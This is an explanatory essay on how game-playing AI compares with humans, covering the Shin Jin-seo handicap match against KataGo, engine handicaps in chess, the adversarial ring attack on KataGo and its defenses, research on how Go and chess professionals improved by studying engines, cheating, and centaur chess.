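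In an early project, AlphaFold sped up the search for a molecule that binds to a drug target. Ren and colleagues, in *AlphaFold accelerates artificial intelligence powered drug discovery* (2023), used a predicted structure of CDK20, a protein linked to liver cancer. They found a molecule that binds to it within 30 days of choosing the target, after making only seven compounds. It bound weakly, at about 9 micromolar, while many finished drugs bind a thousand times more tightly. A second round of design produced a molecule that bound more strongly, but it had yet to be tested in animals or people.

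The best-known AI-designed drug to reach patients is rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed for a disease that scars the lungs. AI helped choose the drug's target and design the molecule. In a trial with 71 patients, published in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 milliliters more after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 milliliters less. The result is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 people, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety.

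*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered drugs had passed the first phase of human testing, well above the usual rate. In the second phase, which begins to test whether a drug works, about 40% had succeeded, roughly the same as for other drugs. The samples were small. We would expect this pattern if AI had become good at making safe, well-behaved molecules but not at choosing which proteins to target. At the end of 2025, regulators had not yet approved any drug designed by AI.

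## Can a head start or an unusual position cancel the advantage?

With a large enough head start, a strong person can beat an engine at chess or Go. At Go, an amateur has beaten top engines without a head start, by leading them into a kind of position they misjudged. Handicap games measure how large a head start is needed to offset superior skill. If two players win equally often when the weaker one starts with an extra knight, the knight makes up for the difference in skill between them, at least at that speed of play. Handicap games also avoid the problem of comparing ratings from separate pools, because the person and the engine play each other.

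### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul, each with a two-stone handicap. He lost the first game and won the next two, by 4.5 and 11.5 points.

Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 361 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Black's first move is worth about seven points, so in an even game White receives roughly that many in compensation. In this match Shin had two black stones on the board before White's first move, and White received only half a point. In an interview with the game designer Frank Lantz, the American Go teacher Nate Morse describes this handicap as about one and a half extra moves. *Standard Go Positions with AI Evaluations*, psygo's collection of engine evaluations, lists each handicap stone as worth 12 to 15 points, so one and a half would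 be worth 18 to 22.5. KataGo's own estimate of Shin's lead was 18.5 points, about a twentieth of the board.

Shin also had far more time. He had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move on four consumer graphics cards. Engines normally keep calculating while the opponent thinks, but 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that the rules did not allow KataGo to do this. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), the stones and the extra time were meant to give the two sides roughly equal chances.

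KataGo has special settings for handicap games, and Morse says the organizers turned some of them down. KataGo's developers created these settings by having copies of the program play each other, with one side searching more than the other. The stronger side learned to try aggressive moves that a weaker opponent would probably answer badly. Without these settings, KataGo chooses moves as if its opponent will reply about as well as it would. That assumption is a poor one when KataGo starts 18 points behind and needs its opponent to make mistakes.

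Even so, few people expected Shin to win. He had told reporters that in training he had beaten the engine with three stones but never with two, according to 羊城晚报's report on the first game.

The third move of that game, an unusual approach to a corner, upset his plans so badly that he wanted to ask for a restart. He played cautiously and slowly lost ground. At move 90 he made a small mistake and then had to kill a large white group in the center, which he failed to do. IT之家's *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026) reports that his estimated chance of winning began at 99% and was falling after move 70, and that KataGo was ahead by move 102. He resigned after 245 moves. The 99% estimate assumes that both sides will play like KataGo from then on, so it was not a realistic forecast for a person.

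In the second game, Shin used up space by leading KataGo into the "flying knife", a long corner sequence that professionals study in advance. It lasted until move 53 and filled almost a quarter of the board, leaving KataGo less room to win points back. Morse thinks KataGo played the complicated sequence to draw mistakes from its opponent, but Shin had memorized the answers, many of them from studying with KataGo. But KataGo was not in its handicap mode, so it may simply have found no better move.

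Shin nearly lost the game in the center. At move 160 he cut off some white stones, which raised his lead from six points to eight but lowered his estimated chance of winning from 99% to 98%, because the position had become more complicated. The estimate later fell as low as 89%. Shin said afterward that at one point he thought he was going to lose. He won by 4.5 points after almost five hours. Morse believes KataGo could have won this game with its handicap settings fully on.

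Shin avoided major fights in the third game. Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) describes how he attacked at move 80, built a strong position from the top of the board to the center, and turned it into territory. He then counted the score repeatedly and played safe moves until the end. According to Morse, Shin gave up some points on purpose to simplify the position.

| Game | Result | Moves | Points KataGo won back |
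|---|---|---|---|
| July 17 | KataGo won by resignation | 245 | More than 18.5 |
| July 19 | Shin won by 4.5 | 290 | 14 |
| July 21 | Shin won by 11.5 | 221 | 7 |

### How much can three games show?

Winning two games out of three is consistent with almost any level of ability. A 95% interval for Shin's chance of winning a game under these conditions runs from about 9% to 99%.

FineArt, an engine from the Chinese company Tencent, regularly plays professionals online and gives them two stones. Morse says it wins about 90% of these games, and slightly fewer against the very best players. If Shin had only a 10% chance of winning each game against KataGo, he would win at least two out of three in about one in 36 matches of this kind. So his chance was probably higher. Possible reasons are that he is stronger than the typical professional, that he had hours to think while FineArt's opponents get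 a minute a move, and that KataGo was playing under restrictions.

The winning margins also don't show that Shin would have kept the third game close with a much smaller head start. Morse mentions this possibility, since KataGo won back only seven points in that game, but does not believe it. A player who is far ahead can give up points for safety, but with a smaller lead Shin would have had to accept fights that he avoided. We can reasonably conclude only that two stones, with a large time advantage, gave the best human player a real chance against a somewhat restrained KataGo.

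A Go program can be almost unbeatable on even terms and still lose to someone with a head start, because a small advantage in points can produce a huge advantage in results. Elo ratings imply that a top professional would win fewer than one even game in thousands against the strongest programs. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an engine outscores a person by an average of 15 points a game, with a standard deviation of 6, and that the margins follow a bell curve. On even terms, the person would win about one game in 160. With an 18-point head start, equal to about a twentieth of the board, the person would win about 69% of the time.

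Morse describes KataGo's usual way of winning as a slow grind. The human rarely makes an obvious mistake, but loses a tenth or a fifth of a point again and again. He thinks Shin calculated sequences of moves better than KataGo during the match. KataGo's advantage was in judgment, such as estimating which of two quite different positions is worth a point more. A head start helps because the person can choose the simpler position even when it is worth slightly less.

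A perfect player might not be able to give Shin a much larger handicap. Morse believes that KataGo is within one stone, or about 14 points, of perfect play, mainly because the strongest engines barely beat one another. His estimate fits an old saying among Go players that a top professional would need three stones against God. But engines trained in similar ways may share the same errors, which would make them look closer to perfect play than they are. An engine that exploited a particular person's weaknesses might also be able to give that person more stones than a perfect player could.

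The sponsors apparently plan to hold the match every year. Morse has heard that in the next match KataGo may be allowed to calculate during its opponent's turns and use its full handicap settings. If Shin wins again at two stones, that would be much stronger evidence than his first victory.

### What is a queen worth?

In chess, the stronger side usually gives a handicap by removing one of its pieces. A simple calculation suggests that even a superhuman engine would lose to a grandmaster if it started without its queen. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helped develop the engine Komodo, estimates that a pawn is worth about 200 Elo points. A queen is worth nine or ten pawns, or about 2,000 points. If AlphaZero is rated 3500 with all its pieces, it would play at about 1500 without its queen, and a grandmaster rated 2500 would have an expected score of 0.997 against it.

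The weak step is multiplying the value of one pawn by ten. Beginners lose pieces so often that an extra pawn hardly affects their results, while between two strong engines it can decide the game. The Elo value of a piece therefore depends on who is playing, and a queen need not be worth ten times as many Elo points as a pawn.

Games with small handicaps don't reveal the problem. In January 2016 Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, giving him a different small advantage in each, such as an extra pawn or several free moves. Nakamura drew three and lost one. Komodo's win in 2020 after starting two pawns down also fits the estimate. Starting two pawns down would lower its playing strength by 400 rating points, so an engine rated 3400 would still play at 3000, above any person.

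A match with a larger handicap went very differently. In April 2020 Komodo played six games without one of its knights against the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon, who won 5–1. If a knight is worth three pawns, or 600 rating points, an engine rated 3400 should have played at 2800 and scored about 85% against a grandmaster rated 2500. Komodo scored 17%, which corresponds to a rating of about 2200. The missing knight seems to have lowered its playing strength by around 1,200 points, twice the estimate. Six games are too few to give an exact figure, but luck is very unlikely to explain so large a difference.

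Komodo was handicapped by its method as well as by the missing knight. A conventional engine chooses moves as if the opponent will always find the best reply. Suppose it is losing and has two possible moves. After the first, any sensible reply wins for the opponent. After the second, the opponent can win even faster, but only with one difficult reply that a person would miss 30% of the time. The engine chooses the first move because the second is worse against perfect play. But the second move would give it a much better chance against a person.

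The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero later trained networks to play without a knight, rook or queen. These networks learn from games that start with the piece missing, and the search can assume a weaker opponent. They avoid exchanging pieces, because each exchange makes the opponent's extra material easier to use, and they keep the position complicated to give the person more chances to make mistakes.

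The knight-odds network has beaten many grandmasters at blitz, where each player has only a few minutes for the whole game. The queen-odds network regularly beats strong club players, who would easily beat an opponent rated 1500. Both networks are easier to beat at slower speeds, because they depend on mistakes that people make less often when they have time to check their moves.

So the estimate overrated Komodo's chances without a knight and underrated Leela's without a queen. Its conclusion is probably still right for serious games, in which a grandmaster with an extra queen and hours to think should reliably beat any engine. But the number of Elo points an engine loses by playing without a queen depends on the time limit and on how well the engine plays for human mistakes, so the loss won't always be 2,000 points.

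### Positions that Stockfish misjudges

People can also look for positions that an engine evaluates wrongly. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives an example in which White has more pieces but cannot break through. A person can quickly see that the game is a draw, because Black can move the king back and forth forever. Chess players call such a defensive position a fortress. Stockfish rates White as clearly winning until its search gets close enough to the point where the fifty-move rule applies. That rule lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. Leela does no better on these positions.

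The post also describes the problem in an ordinary puzzle. Its author and a friend calculated ten moves ahead and found a fortress, but the engine recommended a line that it later recognized as a draw.

A commenter says the developers haven't fixed this because they accept a change to Stockfish only after it has passed a large series of games between versions of the engine. Fortresses are rare, and code to detect them hasn't added enough strength to justify the extra complexity. The commenter thinks a slightly weaker Stockfish without this blind spot would be fairly easy to make. The author suspects a deeper problem, that the engine judges positions piece by piece while people see them as a whole. Some composed chess problems have solutions hundreds of moves long that a person can understand because each move is forced, but an engine gets lost in the side branches.

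The post concludes that an AI need not be better than people at everything to defeat them, which is clearly true in chess. Even if a person understands fortresses better than Stockfish, a fortress only saves a draw, and Stockfish will usually have won long before the person reaches one.

Locked positions were once a more practical way to beat chess engines. In 2008 Nakamura beat Rybka in a 271-move blitz game. He blocked the position completely and waited while the engine, whose evaluation put it ahead, gave up material to avoid a draw under the fifty-move rule. Nobody has found a reliable way to do this to today's Stockfish from the normal starting position. In Go, however, researchers found a weakness that a player could exploit in almost every game.

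### The attack on KataGo

Shin was the first professional to beat KataGo in an official match. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls him the first human to defeat it, but an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, had won 14 of 15 games against it in early 2023, without a handicap or computer help during play.

He was using a method from *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, a paper he wrote with Tony Wang and others. They had trained a program, called the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. During its search, the adversary used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the adversary took only a small fraction of the computation used to train KataGo.

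The first successful adversary won on a scoring technicality. It tricked KataGo into ending the game while a few of the adversary's stones were still inside KataGo's territory. Any human player would have treated those stones as dead, but under the computer rules the researchers used, they were not. Go players objected that this was not really a win at Go, and the researchers later found an attack that did not depend on the scoring rules.

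In Go, a connected group of stones dies if the opponent fills every empty point next to it. In the new attack, KataGo surrounds a small group of the adversary's stones with a ring of its own, and the adversary then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The website *Adversarial policies in Go* describes one of these games. By move 9 the adversary had played so badly that KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90%. At move 20 the adversary began to build a group that looked dead, and at move 74 it started to use those stones in an encirclement that took more than 100 further moves.

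*Analysing KataGo* (Husna, 2024) reports that the adversaries won over 99% of games against KataGo without search and over 97% when it used some search. Wang and colleagues had given KataGo enough search to be superhuman in ordinary games. More search helped KataGo, but the attack still won most games when KataGo examined about ten million positions per move.

Amateurs can easily beat the adversary, which beats KataGo, which in turn beats almost any amateur who doesn't know the trick. A single Elo number for each player cannot describe this circle. Ratings predict results well among opponents who play in normal ways, but a high rating does not rule out losing to an opponent who uses a method the player has never met.

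Pelrine even beat a KataGo program after giving it a nine-stone head start. Three years later Shin, a far better player, needed a two-stone head start against KataGo to have a fair chance. Knowing about one flaw helped Pelrine more than all of Shin's additional skill helped Shin, as long as the flaw remained.

The same attack beat other leading Go programs that the adversary had never trained against. Close games between engines may therefore not show how near they are to perfect play, because if they all misjudge rings, none will exploit that weakness in the others.

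### Can training remove the weakness?

KataGo's developers already knew that engines had trouble with unusual shapes and very large fights. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes an earlier attempt to train KataGo on problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, an eighteenth-century Japanese collection. The problem fills the whole board and is reputed to be one of the hardest ever composed. About 70% of the training games began from positions in the problem or in attempted solutions. The other 30% were ordinary games, to keep KataGo from getting worse at normal play.

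After the attack, KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defense and two others by training a new adversary against each improved program.

| Defense | Win rate of the new adversary |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions that people had prepared | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of training against new adversaries | 81% |
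| A different type of network, a vision transformer | 78% |

The defenses worked fairly well against the attacks they were designed for, but each failed against an adversary that had time to find a new one. Most of the new attacks were variants of the ring attack, so the programs had apparently learned to recognize particular examples but not the general rule.

KataGo's standard network passes information across the board mainly between neighboring points, and one theory was that this left it unable to reliably track a group that loops back on itself. A transformer can compare distant points directly, but it had the same weakness, so the standard network's design is probably not the whole explanation. KataGo's latest major release as of mid-2026 added support for transformers, which are stronger for the same amount of computation. On this evidence, switching to a transformer would not by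 itself make KataGo safe from attack.

Morse says the best-known versions of the attack no longer work on KataGo and played no part in Shin's victories. He is sure that other weaknesses exist, and notes that Shin sometimes points out KataGo's mistakes when he comments on games. But he considers such attacks uninteresting, because the developers can train KataGo on any weakness someone finds.

His confidence about the known attacks is compatible with Tseng's results, because the developers can fix a pattern once they have seen it and a new adversary may then find another. No published test seems to have repeated Tseng's experiment on the 2026 version of KataGo, so it is unclear how hard it would be to find a new attack now.

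Finding such a weakness has so far required conditions that a human opponent rarely has. The adversary played a huge number of training games against a copy of KataGo that could not learn from its defeats. Professionals had studied and played against strong Go engines for years without discovering the ring attack. Pelrine learned the attack from a machine, though he could then carry it out on his own.

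## How did human players adapt?

Professionals at chess, Go and poker adapted by studying with the programs that had overtaken them. Go players' opening moves improved within a few years, after decades of almost no change, while the best chess players improved gradually. None of these professionals caught up with the programs, but people still pay to watch them play each other.

### How much did Go players improve?

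Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, graded 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They looked at the first 60 moves of each game and used KataGo as the judge:

quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo's choice would give the player a 52% chance of winning and the player's own move gives 49%, the move's quality is 97, which is 100 minus the three-point difference. Average quality barely changed for 66 years, then began to climb in 2016 and 2017. Most kinds of move improved by about 0.6 points.

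*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) found a similar rise with another engine, Leela Zero, in the first 30 moves of 24,973 games from 2015 to 2019. In February 2017 Leela became the first publicly available engine stronger than any professional. Before then, a professional's move lowered the chance of winning by an average of 2.47 percentage points compared with the engine's best move. Afterward the loss shrank by 0.76 points, or about 30%. Players also made fewer serious errors and chose the engine's favorite move more often. They aren't allowed to consult an engine during a game, so they must have learned this beforehand.

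A player makes 15 of the first 30 moves, so saving 0.76 points on each adds up to about 11 points. By the engine's estimate, a player who had improved this much would leave the opening with a 61% chance of winning against an otherwise equal opponent who had not. But people often lose a lead that an engine would keep. In the blog post *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive player, argues that Shin and colleagues' own data show a minimal effect on human performance. That seems too dismissive about openings, but the effect on who wins is much harder to see because everyone's opponents improved too.

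A higher average also does not mean that an ordinary professional today would beat the champions of 2015. The essayist Henrik Karlsson drew roughly that conclusion from a graph of the data, but corrected himself after the writer Gwern pointed out that the graph's bands showed uncertainty in the average, not the spread among players.

Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older ones, and less skilled professionals gained more than the best. The improvement was largest early in the game, where players can prepare.

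### Did the engines cause it?

Both studies compare play before and after the engines arrived, so another change at the same time could explain part of the rise. The timing suggests that the engines were responsible. Karlsson cites earlier work that dates the start of the rise to the release of Leela Zero, about 18 months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Players had been able to study AlphaGo's published games since 2016, but they couldn't use AlphaGo to analyze positions of their own.

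A commenter on Karlsson's essay explains how testing moves against a Go engine helps players learn. If the engine suggests a move that seems to have an obvious refutation, the player can enter the refutation, see how the engine answers, and discover, for example, that the move works only because of one particular stone nearby. Game records rarely contain that answer, because neither side played the refutation.

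*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a study of Korean Go professionals who were doing military service without access to the new engines. They did not improve significantly, while professionals with access did. This is better evidence that the engines caused the improvement than a simple comparison of play before and after they appeared, though the soldiers probably had less time for Go of any kind.

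These studies also use an engine to rate moves. A player who learns to play like KataGo therefore scores higher when KataGo does the rating, even in positions it evaluates incorrectly. The bias is probably small in ordinary openings, where engines evaluate moves far more accurately than people do, but nobody has an independent measure of move quality.

### Did players copy or understand?

About 40% of all moves in Shin and colleagues' data matched KataGo's first choice. The other 60% also got better after the engines arrived, so players did not improve only by reproducing the engine's first choices. Shin and colleagues do not say how much of the overall improvement came from each group.

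Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorized sequences. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that had never occurred before, yet moves 21 to 50 improved as well. Players also replied better when an opponent had just departed from the engine's line.

Memorized sequences therefore can't be the whole explanation, but players may still have been copying AI moves. A player could play KataGo's second choice, or a move learned from a different engine, and the test would count it as the player's own. Choi and colleagues found that players also became more likely to choose one of Leela Zero's top three or top five moves.

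The paper's title credits novelty with part of the improvement. A move counted as novel if it was the first in its game to produce a sequence missing from all earlier games in the database. After 2016, novel moves came earlier in the game, and the average gap in quality between them and other moves shrank from 0.61 points to 0.09. Novel moves improved almost twice as much as the rest, but each game has only one, so they directly account for only about 3% of the total improvement over 60 moves. Leaving familiar sequences may also have helped players find better moves later, but the study does not establish that it did.

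### Fewer patterns in the corners

Go players usually start in the corners, with standard sequences called joseki. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examines these in nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021, defining a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner. For about 15 years, the four most common patterns made up 8% to 13% of the total. After AI engines arrived, the top four's share rose to as much as 37%. The most popular new pattern, which had almost never appeared before, soon made up 18.7%.

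Go patterns became less varied. Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared shares. For Go patterns, the index rose from about 0.005, the value for 200 equally common patterns, to about 0.05, the value for 20.

The best players converged most on the same patterns. In 2021 the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of those the top tenth of professionals played, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest this is because engines don't explain their moves, so it takes a strong player to see why a new pattern works and how to continue from it. Their earlier study found that weaker professionals gained more in move quality. Both can be true because weaker players had more mistakes to remove and could improve without changing their openings as much.

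Go players now spend less time during a game on prepared corner patterns and more on later stages, which they cannot prepare. Games may therefore have become more alike in the corners without becoming more alike overall. The rise in novel moves fits this, because players can combine a few corner patterns into many different whole-board positions. Part of the rise may also have been temporary, because the same opening moves look original when players first switch to them and conventional in later games.

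The loss of variety looks less dramatic over a longer period. *Opening strategies in the Game of Go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim's study of about four centuries of games, finds that AI caused only a "modest, short-lived disruption" in the diversity of opening moves. It also finds a surge in new openings in the early twentieth century and a decline during the Cold War. Diversity fell recently as many small groups of players who mostly played each other merged into a few large ones. That merging would spread fashions faster even without engines. The different conclusions may partly reflect different measures, since players can vary their opening moves and still follow the same eight-move sequence once a fight in the corner starts.

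### A change that began before AlphaGo

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measured how long professionals leave problems unresolved across the board. In a tense position, the fate of one group of stones depends on what happens to others, so settling one area affects the rest.

To measure this, the researchers place an extra stone at random and use KataGo to estimate how it changes the expected ownership of each group and disputed area. After several trials, they strongly link areas whose ownership tends to shift together, especially if they are close. The tension score is the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths, which grows when many areas affect one another. If every link has a strength of 1, four areas that are all linked to each other score 3, while four areas in two separate pairs score 1.

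Tension in professional games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, rose from about 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then stayed above its old level. General improvement in play does not explain the rise well, because among amateurs tension falls as players get stronger. Beginners create a lot of it by accident in cramped local fights.

Cerioli and colleagues note that the rise began around the time of early tree-search programs such as Crazy Stone. But those programs were much weaker than professionals, who had little reason to imitate them. The internet had also made it easier to study and play strong opponents abroad. Each four-year period in the study contains only about 150 games, so a change in the mix of players or tournaments might also have affected the results. The study supports the view that engines pushed professionals toward more complicated positions after 2016, but some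 of that shift had begun earlier. Human error rates still climb as fights accumulate in the middle game, while those of strong engines stay low.

### Chess players had longer to adjust

Chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977, but Soviet players did not get access until 1989. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) used this gap to compare players with and without computers. They found that training with computers helped players who were less skilled and had few chances to practice, as Choi and colleagues recount. The computers of that time could replace a missing training partner, but they were weaker than the best players, who had little to learn from them.

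Bilalić and colleagues compared Stockfish's choices with 11.6 million moves played from 1985 to 2021 by the top 20 players, the top 20 juniors, the top 20 seniors and their opponents. The top players improved gradually from the mid-1990s and leveled off in the early 2010s. Juniors improved suddenly around 1999, when strong engines on home computers and large online collections of games became available. Their progress also shows in the record for the youngest grandmaster, which Bobby Fischer set at 15 years and 6 months in 1958. His record stood until 1991, and by 2002 the record had fallen to 12 years and 7 months.

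According to Bilalić and colleagues, Strittmatter and colleagues found that the share of best moves played by world champions and their opponents rose by more than 8% between the mid-1990s and 2010, while the top 20 improved by only about 2%. The champions are a much smaller group, so a few unusually accurate players could account for some of the difference.

The neural engines of the late 2010s brought no visible improvement in the play of top chess players. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that chess players had less left to learn because, unlike Go players, they had already trained for a decade with engines stronger than any person. Differences in method probably also contribute to the contrast with Go. The chess study leaves out the first ten moves, which players often know by heart, while the Go studies concentrate on the opening, where players learned most from engines.

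Such a measure can miss a change in style because it compares a player's moves with an engine's choices and doesn't capture how hard those moves make the game for opponents. Carlsen, for example, called AlphaZero his hero in 2019 and became more willing to give up pieces for active play. He went 125 games without a loss between July 2018 and October 2020, but his moves were slightly less accurate by Stockfish's standard than in 2012 and 2013.

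In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut and colleagues (2025) tried to teach chess players ideas that only the machine had. They searched AlphaZero's internal calculations for patterns that separated the lines it chose from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if it was uncommon in human play and if examples of it helped a weaker network choose better moves. Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these patterns, saw AlphaZero's answers, and tried new puzzles of the same kind. All four did better the second time. With so few players and no group that practiced without AlphaZero's answers, the experiment cannot show how much they learned or whether it would help them win games. But it suggests that strong human players can learn some of what a superhuman engine has learned.

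Access to an engine is not enough to make ordinary players learn from it. *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity* followed about 52,000 people on an online chess platform. Most were more likely to request engine analysis after a success than after a failure, although only analysis of failures helped them. Stronger players requested it more often, did so at more useful times and gained more, so the gap between strong and weak players widened. Among Go professionals, the weaker players gained more, but studying with an engine is part of a professional's job.

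*Cultural transmission of move choice in chess* notes that a player can no longer catch many opponents with the same opening surprise, because later opponents will check the answer with an engine. Popular openings are also risky, because the opponent has probably prepared for them. Both give chess players a reason to vary their openings, and this reason seems weaker in Go. Some chess players prefer Chess960, which avoids memorized openings by starting the back-row pieces in one of 960 arrangements. Carlsen helped launch a professional Chess960 tour in 2025.

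### Solvers at the poker table

Poker players study with programs called solvers, which became common after 2015. The user enters the hands each player might hold, the size of the pot, and the bets to consider. The solver then computes an approximate equilibrium strategy for both players. For a particular hand, the strategy might be to bet 70% of the time and check 30%.

Nobody can memorize these percentages for every situation, so players learn simpler rules from them, such as which kinds of hand make good bluffs. Some use the seconds on a watch to randomize a decision. Libratus surprised specialists in 2017 with oversized bets, which are now normal in high-level play. Researchers can't measure how much players have improved as easily as in Go, because players who fold usually don't reveal their cards.

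Online poker sites ban players from using a solver during a hand, when it is much more useful than it is beforehand. In 2020 the site GGPoker closed 13 accounts for doing this and confiscated more than a million dollars. Sites also have to detect bots, programs that play without a person. At the final table of the 2024 World Series of Poker main event, a live tournament, supporters of the eventual winner, Jonathan Tamayo, consulted a laptop between hands. The organizers later tightened the restrictions on electronic help.

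### What became of the profession?

Lee Sedol retired in 2019, saying that even if he became the best player there would be an opponent he could not defeat. In a 2026 MIT Technology Review feature, quoted by towforce (2026) in the forum thread *Article*, Lee says he learned Go as an art and that it stops being art if players copy their moves "from an answer key". Ke Jie drew a different lesson from his 2017 defeat. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts him saying that not a single human had "touched the edge of the truth of Go". Fan Hui, who lost to AlphaGo before either of them, said the games made him see Go completely differently. His world ranking then rose sharply, according to Scientific American's *AI’s Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing*.

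Shin Jin-seo is from the generation that grew up with engines. 羊城晚报 reports that he spends more than ten hours a day with AI and that 37.5% of his moves match its suggestions, compared with an average of 28.5%. That average is lower than the 40% in Shin and colleagues' data, perhaps because their figure covers only the first 60 moves, where players know more of the AI's suggested moves. 장 (2026) reports in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다* that Lee described the gap in skill between himself and Shin Jin-seo as the difference between heaven and earth.

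Engines have also made good training more accessible. A young player once needed regular games with strong professionals, who were mostly men and lived in a few cities. Now anyone with a decent computer can study with a superhuman opponent. Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026), which reprints the MIT Technology Review feature, reports that more women are climbing the rankings as a result. In 2022 Choi Jeong of South Korea became the first woman to reach the final of a major international Go tournament open to both sexes. Wider access is a plausible reason for women's progress, but its effect is hard to separate from other causes, such as more girls taking up the game.

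### Cheating

A phone can now beat any grandmaster, so a chess player needs only a few seconds alone with a phone to gain an advantage. In 2019 the Latvian-Czech grandmaster Igors Rausis admitted cheating after someone photographed him with a phone in a tournament toilet. In 2022 Carlsen withdrew from a tournament after losing to the American grandmaster Hans Niemann and later accused him of cheating. Niemann admitted cheating in some online games when he was younger but denied ever cheating in person, and the world chess federation's investigators found no evidence that he had. In Go, the Korean association suspended a young professional for a year in 2020 for using AI in an online game.

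Organizers guard against cheating by scanning players for electronics, delaying broadcasts, and checking whether anyone's moves match an engine's too often. The match rate alone is weak evidence. If a typical Go professional makes 100 moves in a game and each has a 28.5% chance of matching the engine, the player will match at least 38 of them by chance in about one game in 40. In a tournament of 200 games, several innocent players would do so. A cheat who takes only three moves from the engine would average about 31 matches instead of 28 or 29, which is too small a difference to stand out. Honest players who study hard with engines, such as Shin Jin-seo, also match them more often.

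Cheating probably does not explain the improvement in professional Go. Karlsson notes that the games in Shin and colleagues' database come from in-person tournaments with precautions against cheating. Some events moved online during the pandemic, but the improvement began three years earlier.

### Why people still watch weaker players

As skeptics point out, chess became more popular after machines surpassed people at it. Chess.com passed 100 million members in 2022 and 200 million in 2025, helped by the pandemic, online streaming and the television series *The Queen's Gambit*. Entries in the main event of the World Series of Poker also rose, from 6,737 in 2016, the year before Libratus beat the specialists, to 10,112 in 2024. Beheim thinks AI has been good for Go, because AlphaGo's victory drew public attention and players gained good learning tools. In Japan, though, the number of Go players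 had been falling long before AlphaGo.

Prize money has not always risen. The 2024 world chess championship offered $2.5 million, less than the $3 million Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played for in 1990, even before adjusting for inflation. Top Go professionals can still earn a very good living. In 2020, Shin Jin-seo won about $921,000 and Japan's Iyama Yuta about $1.18 million, according to Choi and colleagues.

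Matches between engines produce better chess than matches between people but attract far smaller audiences, because spectators want to watch people compete. People still watch sprinters for the same reason, although cars are faster. Viewers follow a player's career, share the tension of a decision under pressure, and can imagine themselves in the same position. Engines have also made human chess easier to watch, because a bar on the screen shows who is ahead and when a grandmaster has just made a mistake.

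The rules protect this market by banning engines during play, but most employers and customers have no reason to adopt such a rule. A company that needs a document translated or a part designed wants a good result at a low price, and if it insists on human work, a competitor can use the machine. Even in chess, people still pay to see a grandmaster play, but anyone who only wants to know the best move asks an engine, which is better and free.

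Public interest also supports only a few stars, because millions of people can watch the same game. Most chess professionals depend on teaching, writing or streaming for at least part of their income. Live music, handmade goods and some kinds of care may keep a similar value because customers want a person to provide them. Drug companies have no such preference for human work in structural biology. Structural biologists have kept their jobs because their experiments still supply information that AlphaFold cannot, and they would lose that advantage if a machine could supply it too.

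## Does a person working with a machine still beat the machine alone?

For about a decade after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a strong chess engine played better with a person's help than without it. That advantage then shrank, and there is no good evidence that a person still adds anything at the top level. In other fields, whether a person helps depends mainly on whether they can tell when the machine is wrong.

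Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor base part of their case against superintelligence on teams of people and machines. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that people who use AI are, in any sense that matters, at least as intelligent as the AI. If so, a match between a machine and an unaided person is the wrong test, because in real life the person can use a machine too. Chess players have been testing such teams, which they call centaurs, since the 1990s.

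### Advanced and freestyle chess

In June 1998 Kasparov played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, and both could consult a computer during the games. Kasparov recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (The New York Review of Books) that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. With computers, they drew 3–3. Kasparov was better at calculating tactics, but this didn't help him much when both players had a machine to do it.

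In 2005 an online "freestyle" tournament let people enter in teams and use any computers they liked. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three computers and finished ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with machines could matter more than the strength of the player or the computer. One short tournament is weak support for such a general rule, but there were seven more in the series by 2008. Nickel (2014) writes in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* that the results favored centaurs (humans playing with engines), despite some spectacular successes by engines playing alone.

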